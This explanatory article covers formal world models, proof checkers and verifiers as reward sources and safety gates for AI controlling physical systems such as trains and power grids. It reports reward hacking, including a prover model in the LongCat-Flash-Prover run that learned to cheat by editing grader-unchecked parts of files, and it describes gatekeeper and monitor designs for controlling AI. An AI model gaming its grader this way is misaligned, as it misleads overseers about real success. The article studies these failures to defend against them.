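# Formal world models as reward sources for physical tasks

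## Why proof checkers resist cheating, and what physical tasks change

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how an environment responds to actions, precise enough for a computer to prove statements about it. Engineers write such models for trains, aircraft and insulin pumps, and use them to prove that a controller stays within safe limits. Some researchers now want to use the same models to train AI systems. The AI system proposes an action, a program checks it against the model, and the result becomes the system's reward. The idea comes from mathematics, where AI systems have become strong theorem provers by training with a proof checker's results as reward. Whether it carries over to a train or a power grid depends on what makes a proof checker a good source of reward.

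### Reward and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the current state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Training makes the choices that led to high total reward more likely. Nobody has to show the agent a correct solution, which for hard problems nobody may know. But the agent learns whatever behavior leads to high reward, even if that behavior doesn't solve the problem.

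AlphaProof, a theorem-proving agent from Google DeepMind, is a clear example. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the available hypotheses and the goals still to prove. An action is a "tactic", a short text command that moves the proof forward. The agent loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. The attempt ends when the checker confirms a complete proof or time runs out. After training on about 80 million formal problems, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

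Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The agent does not have to intend it either, because training reinforces any high-scoring shortcut the agent happens to find. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) lists reward hacking among the well-documented failures of reinforcement learning, with chatbots as one example. Chatbot developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and the chatbot learns to exploit that network's weak spots. Software tests can be exploited too: if a grader runs twenty tests, code that only recognises the twenty inputs scores as well as code that works.

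### What makes a proof checker a strong grader

A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a computer program, called a proof checker, can confirm every step from the axioms to the conclusion. In Lean, the proof checker that AlphaProof trained on, programs called tactics build a large data structure called the proof term. Tactics can be elaborate, and anyone can write them. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the finished term and accepts or rejects it.

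Much of the robustness comes from that division. The kernel only checks proof terms, as the Lean manual explains, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness. At worst, the tactic builds a term that the kernel rejects. Nobody needs to understand or trust the billions of parameters in an AI system that writes tactics either, because a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it. Other programmers have written their own kernels. Lean (2026) lists several in slides from June and notes that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone.

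A proof also covers every case, so a theorem about a sorting program holds for all lists, not just the ones tested. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, writes in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that feedback from a trusted kernel is much harder to hack because the AI system must prove correctness for all cases. Evidence from trials is weaker, even when there is a lot of it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

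Finally, persuasive writing can't change a proof checker's result. A confident tone or a long explanation can sway a human rater, or a network that imitates one, but the kernel checks only the proof term, which contains neither.

### Where the grader still fails

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems in 13 released versions, roughly 10,000 problems with duplicates, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify. Some statements were vacuous because their hypotheses contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a valid proof of such a statement doesn't show that the intended problem has been solved. One problem, for example, assumed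 that no number below a certain N was a period of a given sequence, although Lean could prove trivially that one was.

A statement can also be sound but too weak. Aristotle, an AI prover from Harmonic, settled problem 124 on the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in an easier version than Erdős had meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that nobody had noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

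Then there is the software around the kernel. The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, describe a training run in which the share of successful proofs suddenly shot up at around the 80th step. Their grader confirmed that each file compiled and that the target theorem was still in it, but it left the model free to edit everything else in the file, and the model had learned to cheat there. The team wrote a stricter check and resumed training from the step where the trouble began. They then compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 problems:

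| | Proofs that compiled | Proofs that also passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Model that had learned to cheat | 97.9% | 27.9% |
| Model after the repair | 69.8% | 48.7% |

By the loose grader's count the cheating model was far ahead. It was in fact the worse prover by a wide margin.

The kernel can have bugs too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it because the kernel was missing a check. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, because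 of an unrelated bug there. According to the release note for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), the flaw worked even against comparator, Lean's recommended "gold standard" for checking suspect proofs. Those include AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed, according to Lean's manual.

A mismatch between a formal statement and what people meant by it is more serious than a bug in a kernel or a grading script. The bug is in one program, so a patch fixes it for everyone who updates, but the mismatch has no such remedy. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) states that in general no automatic check exists for whether a formalisation is correct, so human experts have to judge it.

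### From a valid proof to a stopping train

Even a proof about ordinary software depends on things outside it. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, along with a Lean proof of its correctness. *Who Watches the Watchers*, from kirancodes.me, tested lean-zip and found two bugs, both outside what the proof covered. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, which no theorem had ruled out. The other was in Lean's runtime, which executes the finished program and was assumed correct in the proof.

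In a cyber-physical system, one in which software controls or reacts to physical processes, the proof takes much more for granted. Consider a train approaching a signal. The specification, a mathematical statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable, is that the train comes to rest before the signal. A very simple formal world model has the train slow down at a constant rate *b* once the brakes go on. A train at speed *v* then covers a distance of *v*²/2*b* before it stops, which gives a theorem:

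*If v² ≤ 2bd, a train that starts braking at distance d from the signal stops at or before it.*

The theorem holds for every speed, every distance and every positive braking rate, and a verifier (the program that checks whether a specification holds relative to a formal world model) can confirm it beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 300 metres from the signal, and the model sets the braking rate *b* to 0.8 metres per second squared. The calculated stopping distance is 250 metres, so a grader built on this model gives full reward for braking now. If wet leaves on the rail cut the real braking rate to 0.4, the train needs 500 metres and passes the signal at about 45 km/h. The theorem is still true, but the model's value for *b* was too high for the wet rail.

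A computer can check by itself whether a proof is valid, but whether a train will stop in time depends on what happens in the physical world. A proof can show only that the train will stop in time if the model is right.

An accident in Wales shows how much can depend on a train's braking rate. On the evening of 21 October 2024, a passenger train was due to wait in a passing loop near Talerddig while another came through on the single line. It braked but failed to stop in the loop, and was still moving at 39 km/h when it hit the oncoming train, according to *Interim Report Released on Talerddig Train Collision in Wales*. One passenger died. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reported in *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) that grip between wheel and rail was low, though not exceptionally so for that area in October. The train had two sanding systems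 that could have mitigated the problem, but they were not working. mynewtown's *Speed and lack of rail adhesion blamed on fatal rail accident* (2026) gives the speed of the approach as the remaining cause. An appendix to RAIB's *Report 08/2026 Talerddig* (2026) is devoted to the blocked sand hoses and the source of the material in them.

A formal proof that assumed normal grip and working sanders would still have been valid that evening, and checking it could not have revealed a blocked hose. The investigators' findings do not concern such a proof.

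### Four ways a physical grader can fail

A grader for physical tasks can go wrong in the proof, the specification, the model, or the measurements that connect the model to the actual train.

| Failure | What goes wrong | With a braking train | In pure mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proof | The verifier accepts an invalid argument | A bug lets a false stopping formula through | The Lean kernel bug of July 2026 |
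| Wrong specification | The proof establishes something other than what people wanted | "Never pass the signal" also holds for a train that never leaves the depot | Erdős problem 124 |
| Wrong model | The environment does not behave as the equations assume | The rails give half the expected braking | No counterpart |
| Wrong measurement | The numbers that enter the check are false | The train is 50 metres closer to the signal than its position reading | No counterpart |

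Formal tools mainly eliminate wrong proofs. This is useful because arguments about moving machinery are long and easy to get wrong by hand, and because an AI system under training pressure will produce many bad ones. The tools only partly help with the other three failures.

A program can search for contradictions and counterexamples in specifications, as the audit of Lean problems did, but it cannot check whether a formula matches its intended meaning. AI systems cannot yet do this reliably either. AI agents working on *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library of results in statistical learning theory, tried to prove three false statements after several rounds of the AI's own review had missed the errors. The agents kept leaving the proofs unfinished and proposing ever larger rewrites, until a human built explicit counterexamples and saw that the statements were wrong.

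The formal model of a physical task can be wrong, and experience with mathematics does little to prepare for this. AlphaProof's millions of training problems came from an automatic translator that sometimes garbled the original question, but this did little harm. As Hubert and colleagues point out, a garbled statement is still a well-formed problem that the agent can try to prove or disprove, so the agent still learns something about proving. An agent trained on a wrong model of a train, however, learns to drive a train that behaves differently from the real one. A formal proof does list its assumptions, such as "the braking rate is at least 0.8", so an engineer can read and dispute them. Whether this one is true depends on brake tests, October weather and the state of the sand hoses. The engineer can choose a more cautious figure, such as 0.4, and the proof still works, but trains must then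 start braking twice as far from the stopping point, even on dry days.

A physical grader needs measurements of the train's speed and position to judge an action, and comparing the prediction with the outcome requires measuring where the train ended up. Either measurement can be wrong even when the model is good. For example, a wheel that locks under hard braking stops turning while the train slides on, so a speed sensor on that axle reads zero, and a grader that relies on the sensor records a successful stop. A proof can allow for measurement errors up to a bound, for example by requiring that the train stop in time even if its true speed is 5 per cent above the reading. But that bound is another assumption about the world, and it does not hold when the wheel slides.

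## Proposals to judge AI actions against a formal world model

The broadest plan for checking AI systems against formal world models is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues gave this name in 2024 to a family of approaches that each combine a world model, a specification and a verifier. Developers can use the verifier's result to decide whether the system may act, or as a reward that shapes what the system learns. Most published proposals use it to permit or block actions, and only a few use it as a reward.

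### How guaranteed safe AI works

In the formal definition, a policy gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything the AI system has observed and done so far. A world model takes a state and an action and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because some uncertainties have unknown probabilities. For example, an engineer may know that a train's braking rate lies between 0.4 and 0.8 metres per second squared without knowing how likely each value is, so the guarantee must hold for every value in that range. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, such as the probability that the train passes the signal. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range, such as below one in a million per journey.

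Dalrymple and colleagues also say that the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the model can't be exact, it should err towards caution by allowing more outcomes than can really occur.

A specification can contain conditions that reward functions usually can't express, such as what would have happened had the AI system done nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. An agent can completely satisfy "Stop before the signal", whereas an agent rewarded with one point for every passenger carried always has a reason to squeeze in one more.

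Each of the three parts allows more or less rigour, and the framework grades them on separate scales:

| | Low levels | Middle levels | Top levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None (0); a trained black-box simulator (1) | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made (2); causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law (4); no model, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
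| Specification (0–7) | None (0); human judges' intuitions (1); ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets (2) | Hand-written formulas for limited properties (3); logic in which neural networks stand for some concepts (4); parts that AI writes and people audit (5) | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety (6); everything people might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None (0); ad hoc tests (1); standard tests (2) | Randomised tests and automated searches for failures (3–5); searches that would cover every case if they ran forever (6–7) | Known coverage after a finite time (8); a sound limit on the probability of failure, including outright proof (9); a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

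For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. The theorem about the braking train rates very well on that scale, since anyone with school algebra can read its proof, and its specification is clearly level 3. Its world model is harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers write by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, to reach level 4 or 5. That seems too high for the train model, because no law of physics gives its constant braking rate of 0.8. Somebody chose the figure from brake tests and experience, so level 3, an expert audit, is about the most one can claim for it.

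The guarantee can take several forms. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets the specification. If nobody can find one, the next best is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, followed by an estimate of that bound that is sure to converge with enough computation. All of these hold relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for carrying a guarantee over to the real world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of *n* steps, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

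A one-hour train journey divided into steps of one second has an *n* of 3,600. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any given second, the formula guarantees safety with a probability of about 70 per cent, even if the proof is perfect. At one in 10 million, the figure rises to 99.96 per cent. The proof does not contribute to this improvement, because ε has to come from measurements and judgement about rails, brakes and weather. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate one objection to the whole programme, that much of the world is too complex for anyone to get ε that low.

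### Training signal or final check

Dalrymple and colleagues explain how a verifier's results would train an AI system in only one place, where they discuss mathematics. Proofs about AI systems currently take a great deal of expert labour. To automate this work, they propose training two models together. A translator turns statements from the mathematical and computer science literature into formal language, and a prover tries to prove them. If the proof checker accepts a proof, and the formal statement is useful for proving other statements in the way its informal original was, the translation counts as correct and the translator trains on it. The prover trains on its successful proofs. The usefulness condition matters because a mistranslated statement can also be provable.

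Nothing in this loop interacts with the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an AI system that deals only with a theorem prover can take no consequential actions.

For AI systems that act, the framework requires the verifier to approve the output before it has any effect, however the developer produced the system. The verifier may approve the whole policy before deployment or check outputs during operation. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the operator to watch for signs that the world model is inaccurate and to have a trustworthy backup ready, since just switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe. They say little about training such systems against the verifier, but they call it crucial to bring formal methods into the training of neural networks. They suggest that ideas from program synthesis, where a verifier guides the search for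 a correct program, could help.

A world model's errors are more likely to be exploited when it supplies rewards than when it serves as a gate. A gate checks a finished system, which may never have encountered those errors. Training runs through a huge number of attempts and reinforces the ones that score well, including any that score well only because the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about specifications, noting that a proxy for "harm" may track actual harm in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy. In practice the two uses overlap, because a developer who retrains a system after every failed check until it passes is using the check as a slow reward.

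### ARIA's plan for gatekeepers

ARIA set out to build such a system. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI system that works out the real-world consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits. The thesis named power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks as possible first domains. Dalrymple wanted problems that scientists already understood and could predict in principle, and that were difficult mostly because they had many parts.

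In this plan the verifier had a part in training as well as in deployment. Dalrymple listed two methods:

- In probabilistic shielding, training skips any action that the verifier would reject, so the agent wastes no time on it.
- In counterexample-guided reinforcement learning, the verifier returns specific cases in which the specification fails, and these become extra training data.

Shielding limits the actions the agent can choose, and counterexamples change which situations it trains on. Neither method uses the verifier's result as the reward. The finished system would also have a backup policy with poorer performance but stronger safety guarantees, and would switch to it whenever verification of the main policy failed.

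Dalrymple accepted somewhat weaker evidence than the framework requires for strong guarantees. The thesis allowed verifiers from level 7, which give correct answers only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided they also actively searched for the worst cases.

The programme had three parts. The first was to build the languages and software for models, specifications and proofs. The second, with £18m for a single non-profit organisation, was to develop the machine learning. It was supposed to produce, at least in simulation, a learned controller that had provable safety bounds and outperformed uncertified controllers. The third was to try the method in industry. In its call for applications, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4m to ten teams for a first phase and planned a second phase of £8.4m about a year later.

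### The turn to cybersecurity

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part, shortly before applications for its main phase were due. Explaining the decision in an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, showed the same trend. Many of the skills that the £18m was meant to buy seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would succeed.

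Dalrymple made his remark that feedback from a trusted kernel is much harder to "reward hack" in this interview, while discussing software. He was describing how AI companies might use ARIA's tools as training tasks, for example by having an AI model write a firewall or a cryptographic protocol together with a proof of its correctness. In those tasks, the proof is about the program that will run. He did not extend the remark to power grids or vehicles, where the proof is about a formal model of the physical system.

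ARIA next cut back the physical applications, announcing on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it would not go ahead with the second call for cyber-physical projects. Teams from the first phase could finish their work. The programme was meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat interface. That plan assumed that companies might not publicly release high-risk AI that could be used for both good and harm, but ARIA said the pace of progress had proved this wrong. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director.

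A new version of the thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18m to the tooling and gave another reason for the change. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient instead. It would start with cybersecurity, where AI is making attacks easier and formal methods already have a track record. In an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attack by expert testers. In the interview, Dalrymple had given a more practical reason, that feedback comes much faster in information technology.

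Cyber-physical control is a later target, for when the tools have matured. Ammann describes a possible system with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and a guarantee that covers all three together. For a neural network that controls a power grid, she thinks a conventional proof may not be achievable. AI systems would then search for a certificate, a mathematical object that implies the desired property and is far easier to check than to find. She leaves open how a regulator or another company could come to trust someone else's proof.

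By November 2026 the software work was well under way. On the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each result. ARIA attributes all these changes to timing and urgency. It reports neither a failed attempt at a gatekeeper for a physical system nor a working one.

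### What the physical projects produced

SAGEflex, one of the first-phase projects, ran from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page. It concerned the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries joining the British power grid. Together they could do the work of several large power plants by shifting when they draw or supply electricity, but no central computer can direct them all. Multi-agent reinforcement learning could coordinate them, but grid operators have not adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees. The team planned to build test problems and a training platform, then extend the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow.

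The main result of *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) is a training method that gives each device its own neural network, which acts on local observations without communicating with the others. Training uses a model of how power flows in a three-phase distribution network. The model is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in one device's action would alter conditions on the network. This gives richer feedback than a reward, which scores an action but doesn't give the direction in which to change it. However, a power-flow model alone is a weaker safeguard than a verifier, because it calculates what happens in the cases that come up in training and provides no proof about other cases.

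The *ARIA SAGEflex* page from PSAL, Oxford's power systems laboratory, lists one other key output but no working gatekeeper. That output is a demonstration that AI data centres could help keep the grid's frequency stable, using reinforcement learning to continually adjust the processors' power limits.

A second project, on drug supply chains, has mostly been preparatory. ARIA reports that the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes. According to HASH's *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has moved away from using machine learning to build world models in its new thesis. HASH is continuing that work with its own money and is looking for partners in manufacturing and related fields.

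### Mitsch's proposal: a reward from the proof

A much smaller proposal, Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, makes the reward an explicit part of the design. It sketches a process that uses a single formal model to prove safety, supervise the controller while it runs, and generate part of the controller's reward during training.

An engineer starts with an incomplete specification. It contains the basic safety condition, such as "never collide", and lists either situations or responses, but not which responses are safe in which situations. Software fills the gaps, either by calculating the safe actions from the model or by examining an existing neural network and summarising what it does in each situation. The result is a control envelope, a set of rules of the form "in situation P, any action that satisfies Q is allowed". For a train, one rule might allow any action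 while the signal is far away, and another might allow only full braking once the remaining distance gets close to the stopping distance.

A theorem prover then checks that the rules cover every situation and that no permitted action leads to a collision at any time in the future. Mitsch considers the unlimited time span important. Tools that calculate all the states a system could reach, with the neural network included, accumulate so much approximation error that in practice their guarantees last for seconds at most, which is too short for a flight of several hours. Mitsch avoids this by leaving the network out of the proof and reasoning only about the envelope. A separate tool then checks whether the network stays inside the envelope. When either check fails, the counterexamples can guide retraining.

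Another program derives a controller monitor from the proved model. The monitor is a formula that tests whether the proof allows a chosen action. Evaluating it takes little computation, so it can run alongside the controller and switch to a safe fallback when necessary. But a controller that the monitor keeps overruling is not a good controller, and using the monitor only as a shield confines learning to the options that engineers have already verified. Mitsch therefore also turns the monitor into a number, the safety margin, and includes it in the reward. A negative margin means that the action will lead to a violation unless the fallback steps in.

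In the earlier example, the train is 300 metres from the signal and needs 250 metres to stop, so braking now leaves 50 metres to spare. At 20 metres per second, coasting for two more seconds uses 40 of those metres and is still allowed. Coasting for three seconds uses 60, which leaves the train 10 metres less than it needs to stop. The train is still 240 metres from the signal, but the agent already gets a bad score for the decision that made the overrun unavoidable. So in training on real equipment, nobody has to let the train run past the signal for the agent to learn from the mistake.

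Signal temporal logic, a common language for conditions on behaviour over time, can also express such a forward-looking rule, but the engineer has to work it out and phrase it carefully by hand. In Mitsch's approach, the engineer writes only "don't pass the signal", and the forward-looking condition is derived from the model and the proof.

A safety margin does not help the train reach its destination, so Mitsch suggests also using liveness proofs, which show that a system can reach a goal. Such a proof often contains a measure of progress, and the agent could earn reward for reaching the goal faster than the proof requires. Mitsch presents this as a challenge for future work. Tools exist for several of the other steps, but the paper reports no experiment with the complete process. Mitsch also notes that the guarantees depend on how well the formal model and the training environment represent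 the real one. One suggestion is to compare safety margins in training with those in operation, since a difference could reveal that conditions have changed.

### Where a formal model can enter the grading

These proposals use formal models at different points, which affects what an agent can learn from the models. The table lists the main options, using the same train as an example.

| Use of the model | What the check takes in | What comes out | With the braking train |
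|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one action | The current state and the proposed action | A number for that action, which becomes part of the reward | Coasting for three more seconds scores −10 metres |
| Scoring a recorded trajectory | The record of a whole run, real or simulated from the model | One score for the run | Stopping 12 metres short scores +12, and overrunning by 8 metres scores −8 |
| Blocking actions | The current state and the proposed action, before it takes effect | Permission or a safe replacement; the reward need not change | The shield applies the brakes when the agent tries to coast for too long |
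| Certifying a whole controller | The controller and every situation that the model covers | A certificate, or a counterexample for further training | The controller stops in time from every speed and distance at which the model says stopping is possible |

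## How KeYmaera X describes and proves a physical system safe

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems in which software controls physical motion. One of its developers is Mitsch, who proposed drawing rewards from proofs. Engineers have used it on ground robots, railways and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its models are hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps, such as a decision to brake, with continuous change, such as the motion that follows. Users write these models and prove properties of them in differential dynamic logic (dL). A train approaching a lower speed limit illustrates this.

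### The train as a program

A model in dL is a short program that covers both the controller and the physics. It has six building blocks:

| Building block | Notation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | `x := e` | *x* takes the value of *e*; `x := *` gives it an arbitrary number |
| Test | `?Q` | The run continues if *Q* is true and ends, discarded, if it is false |
| Choice | `α ∪ β` | Either *α* or *β* runs |
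| Sequence | `α; β` | *α* runs, then *β* |
| Differential equation | `{x′ = f(x) & Q}` | *x* changes continuously for any length of time, as long as *Q* stays true |
| Repetition | `α*` | *α* runs any number of times, including zero |

Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted their train model from an earlier formal model of a train protection system. The train has position *p*, speed *v* and acceleration *a*. A new speed limit *d* (a distance in the earlier stopping example) begins at position *e*. The constants are the maximum acceleration *A*, the maximum braking *B*, the cruising speed *vdes* and the longest time *ε* between control decisions.

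```
(
1   (  ( ?v ≤ vdes;  a := *;  ?−B ≤ a ≤ A )
2    ∪ ( ?v ≥ vdes;  a := *;  ?−B ≤ a ≤ 0 )  );
3   if ( e − p ≤ S ) then a := −B;
4   t := 0;
5   { p′ = v,  v′ = a,  t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε }
)*
```

Lines 1 and 2 are the speed controller. Up to cruising speed, it may pick any acceleration between full braking and full power. Above cruising speed, it may brake or hold its speed, but not accelerate. To express "any value in this range", the model assigns an arbitrary number and then discards the run if the number is out of range. The model leaves the choice within each range open so that a proof covers every speed controller that keeps to these ranges, whether an engineer wrote it or a neural network learned it.

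Line 3, the automatic train protection, overrides the speed controller with full braking once the remaining distance, *e* − *p*, falls to *S*. Line 4 resets a clock. Line 5 describes the physics, in which position changes at the rate *v*, speed at the rate *a* and the clock at the rate 1. The conditions after the "&" mean that braking can't push the train backwards and that at most *ε* seconds pass before the controller runs again. The outer loop repeats all this any number of times.

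### Where the braking condition comes from

The model is only safe if *S* is large enough. Qian and Mitsch use

*S = (v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)*

Suppose train protection does not intervene. Its next chance may come *ε* seconds later, and in the worst case the train accelerates at full power until then. In that time the train covers *x* = *vε* + *Aε*²/2 metres, which is the last bracket. It then needs another (*A*/*B*)*x* metres to lose the speed it gained, because full power adds 2*A* to the square of the speed for every metre travelled and full braking removes 2*B*. Slowing from the original speed *v* to the limit *d* takes a further (*v*² − *d*²)/2*B* metres. The three distances add up to *S*.

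For a train that coasts (*A* = 0) and has to stop (*d* = 0), the formula simplifies to *v*²/2*B* + *vε*. This is the stopping distance from the earlier example plus the distance covered while coasting.

Qian and Mitsch applied the model to a simulated vehicle with *A* = *B* = 3 metres per second squared and a decision every 0.1 seconds. The speed limit drops from 80 to 40 km/h at one point on its route. At 80 km/h, *S* is about 66 metres, and the delay accounts for less than 5 metres of that. If the controller decided only once a second, *S* would be about 109 metres.

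### What the theorem means

The formula [*α*]*P* is true if *P* holds after every run of the program *α*. (Its counterpart ⟨*α*⟩*P* needs only one such run, and is useful for showing that a system can reach a goal.) With positive constants and a limit *d* of at least zero, a safety theorem for the train is

```
v ≥ 0 and v² − d² ≤ 2B(e − p)  →  [ train model ] ( p ≥ e → v ≤ d )
```

So if the train starts at a point where full braking would still slow it to *d* in time, it will never go faster than *d* beyond *e*, whatever the speed controller does. The theorem covers every moment of the journey because the motion in line 5 may stop at any time and the loop may end after any round, so each moment is the end of some run.

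Tests can make such a theorem vacuous, just as contradictory hypotheses do in the Lean problems. If no action can pass the controller's tests, every run is discarded, and [*α*]*P* is true because there are no runs left to check. A careful modeller therefore makes sure that some action is always available.

### How the proof goes

The loop has no fixed number of rounds, so nobody can check them one by one. The proof instead needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true through any one round and implies the safety condition. Here the invariant is that the train can still brake in time, *v*² − *d*² ≤ 2*B*(*e* − *p*), and that *v* ≥ 0. The theorem already requires this at the start. It implies safety because the right-hand side is zero or negative once the train has reached *e*, so *v* can't exceed *d*. The safety condition can't itself be the invariant, because a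 train at 80 km/h one metre before *e* satisfies it but violates it a moment later. The hardest part of the proof is showing that one round preserves the invariant.

The axioms of dL split the round into smaller pieces. A claim about a choice becomes a claim about each option, a test becomes an assumption, and an assignment becomes a substitution. This leaves two cases: train protection has ordered full braking, or the remaining distance is greater than *S*.

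Under full braking, the proof can use a differential invariant instead of solving the differential equation for the train's position over time. The invariant is equivalent to *v*² + 2*Bp* ≤ *d*² + 2*Be*. The right-hand side is constant, and the left-hand side changes at the rate 2*v*·*v*′ + 2*B*·*p*′. Line 5 gives *v*′ = −*B* and *p*′ = *v*, so this rate is −2*Bv* + 2*Bv* = 0, and the inequality stays true for as long as the train brakes. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) calls working with explicit solutions "hopeless" for serious differential equations. He also reports that dL can prove every true differential-equation invariant expressible in real arithmetic and disprove every false one.

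If the remaining distance is greater than *S*, the equation is easy to solve because the acceleration is constant until the next decision. After *t* seconds the speed is *v* + *at* and the position is *p* + *vt* + *at*²/2. Substituting these into the invariant leaves an inequality that involves only real numbers, and the calculation used to derive *S* shows that it holds. An algorithm can in principle settle any such question of real arithmetic, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists" in the formula.

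No algorithm can find the whole proof for every hybrid program because the general problem is undecidable, so developers combine automation with manual work (Fulton and Platzer, *Safe AI for CPS*). Language models have recently begun to do some of the manual work.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem holds for all positive values of *A*, *B* and *ε*, and for journeys of any length. An engineer can reuse it for a different train by putting in different numbers, but has to justify those numbers some other way. The guarantee would break if the brakes were weaker than *B*, as on the wet rail in the earlier example, or if the computer sometimes took a second to respond instead of 0.1. A wrong reading of position or speed could also break it, because the model treats both readings as exact. Line 3 also applies full braking force instantly, whereas a real air brake takes time to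 reach full force.

The modeller can weaken an assumption, but the controller must then be more cautious. Fulton and Platzer's model of a car adds an unknown disturbance, between two fixed bounds, to the acceleration. The proof then allows only for the braking that remains after the worst disturbance, so the car must brake earlier, as the train must when its assumed braking rate is more cautious. Fulton and Platzer insist on covering every disturbance within the bounds, since even one with a probability of 5 per cent may occur at some point on a long drive.

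Platzer uses a bouncing ball to show how a proof depends on its model. He proves that the ball never rises above its starting height, using a model in which it loses no energy when it hits the ground. A real ball does lose energy, so it bounces lower each time. KeYmaera X accepts the proof anyway, because it doesn't check whether the model matches a real system. It would still accept the proof if someone renamed the file from `bouncing-ball.kyx` to `car.kyx`, but the proof wouldn't show that a car is safe.

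### The core and the outside solvers

Like Lean, KeYmaera X has a small trusted core, with fewer than 2,000 lines of code. Bugs in its tactics, its automatic search for invariants or its user interface therefore don't affect soundness. According to Platzer, the core contains a verbatim copy of each axiom, a mechanism for substitution and renaming, and some ordinary logical rules added for speed. Researchers have also proved the soundness of dL's rules in the proof checkers Isabelle/HOL and Coq.

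KeYmaera X sends the arithmetic left at the end of a proof to Mathematica, a commercial mathematics package, or to Z3, an automated solver, and a bug in either could let a false theorem through. For some formulas it can instead use a witness, a set of polynomials that makes the answer easy to check, but in practice this works only for problems of medium complexity. Other methods produce a complete proof of the arithmetic but can't handle many variables. Apart from any errors in the model itself, a KeYmaera X theorem therefore usually rests on more unverified software than a Lean theorem does.

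### Comparison with reachability tools

Reachability tools calculate all the states a system could reach, without needing the user to invent an invariant. If none of those states is unsafe, the system is safe for the period covered. But Mitsch pointed out that the tools' approximation errors build up over time.

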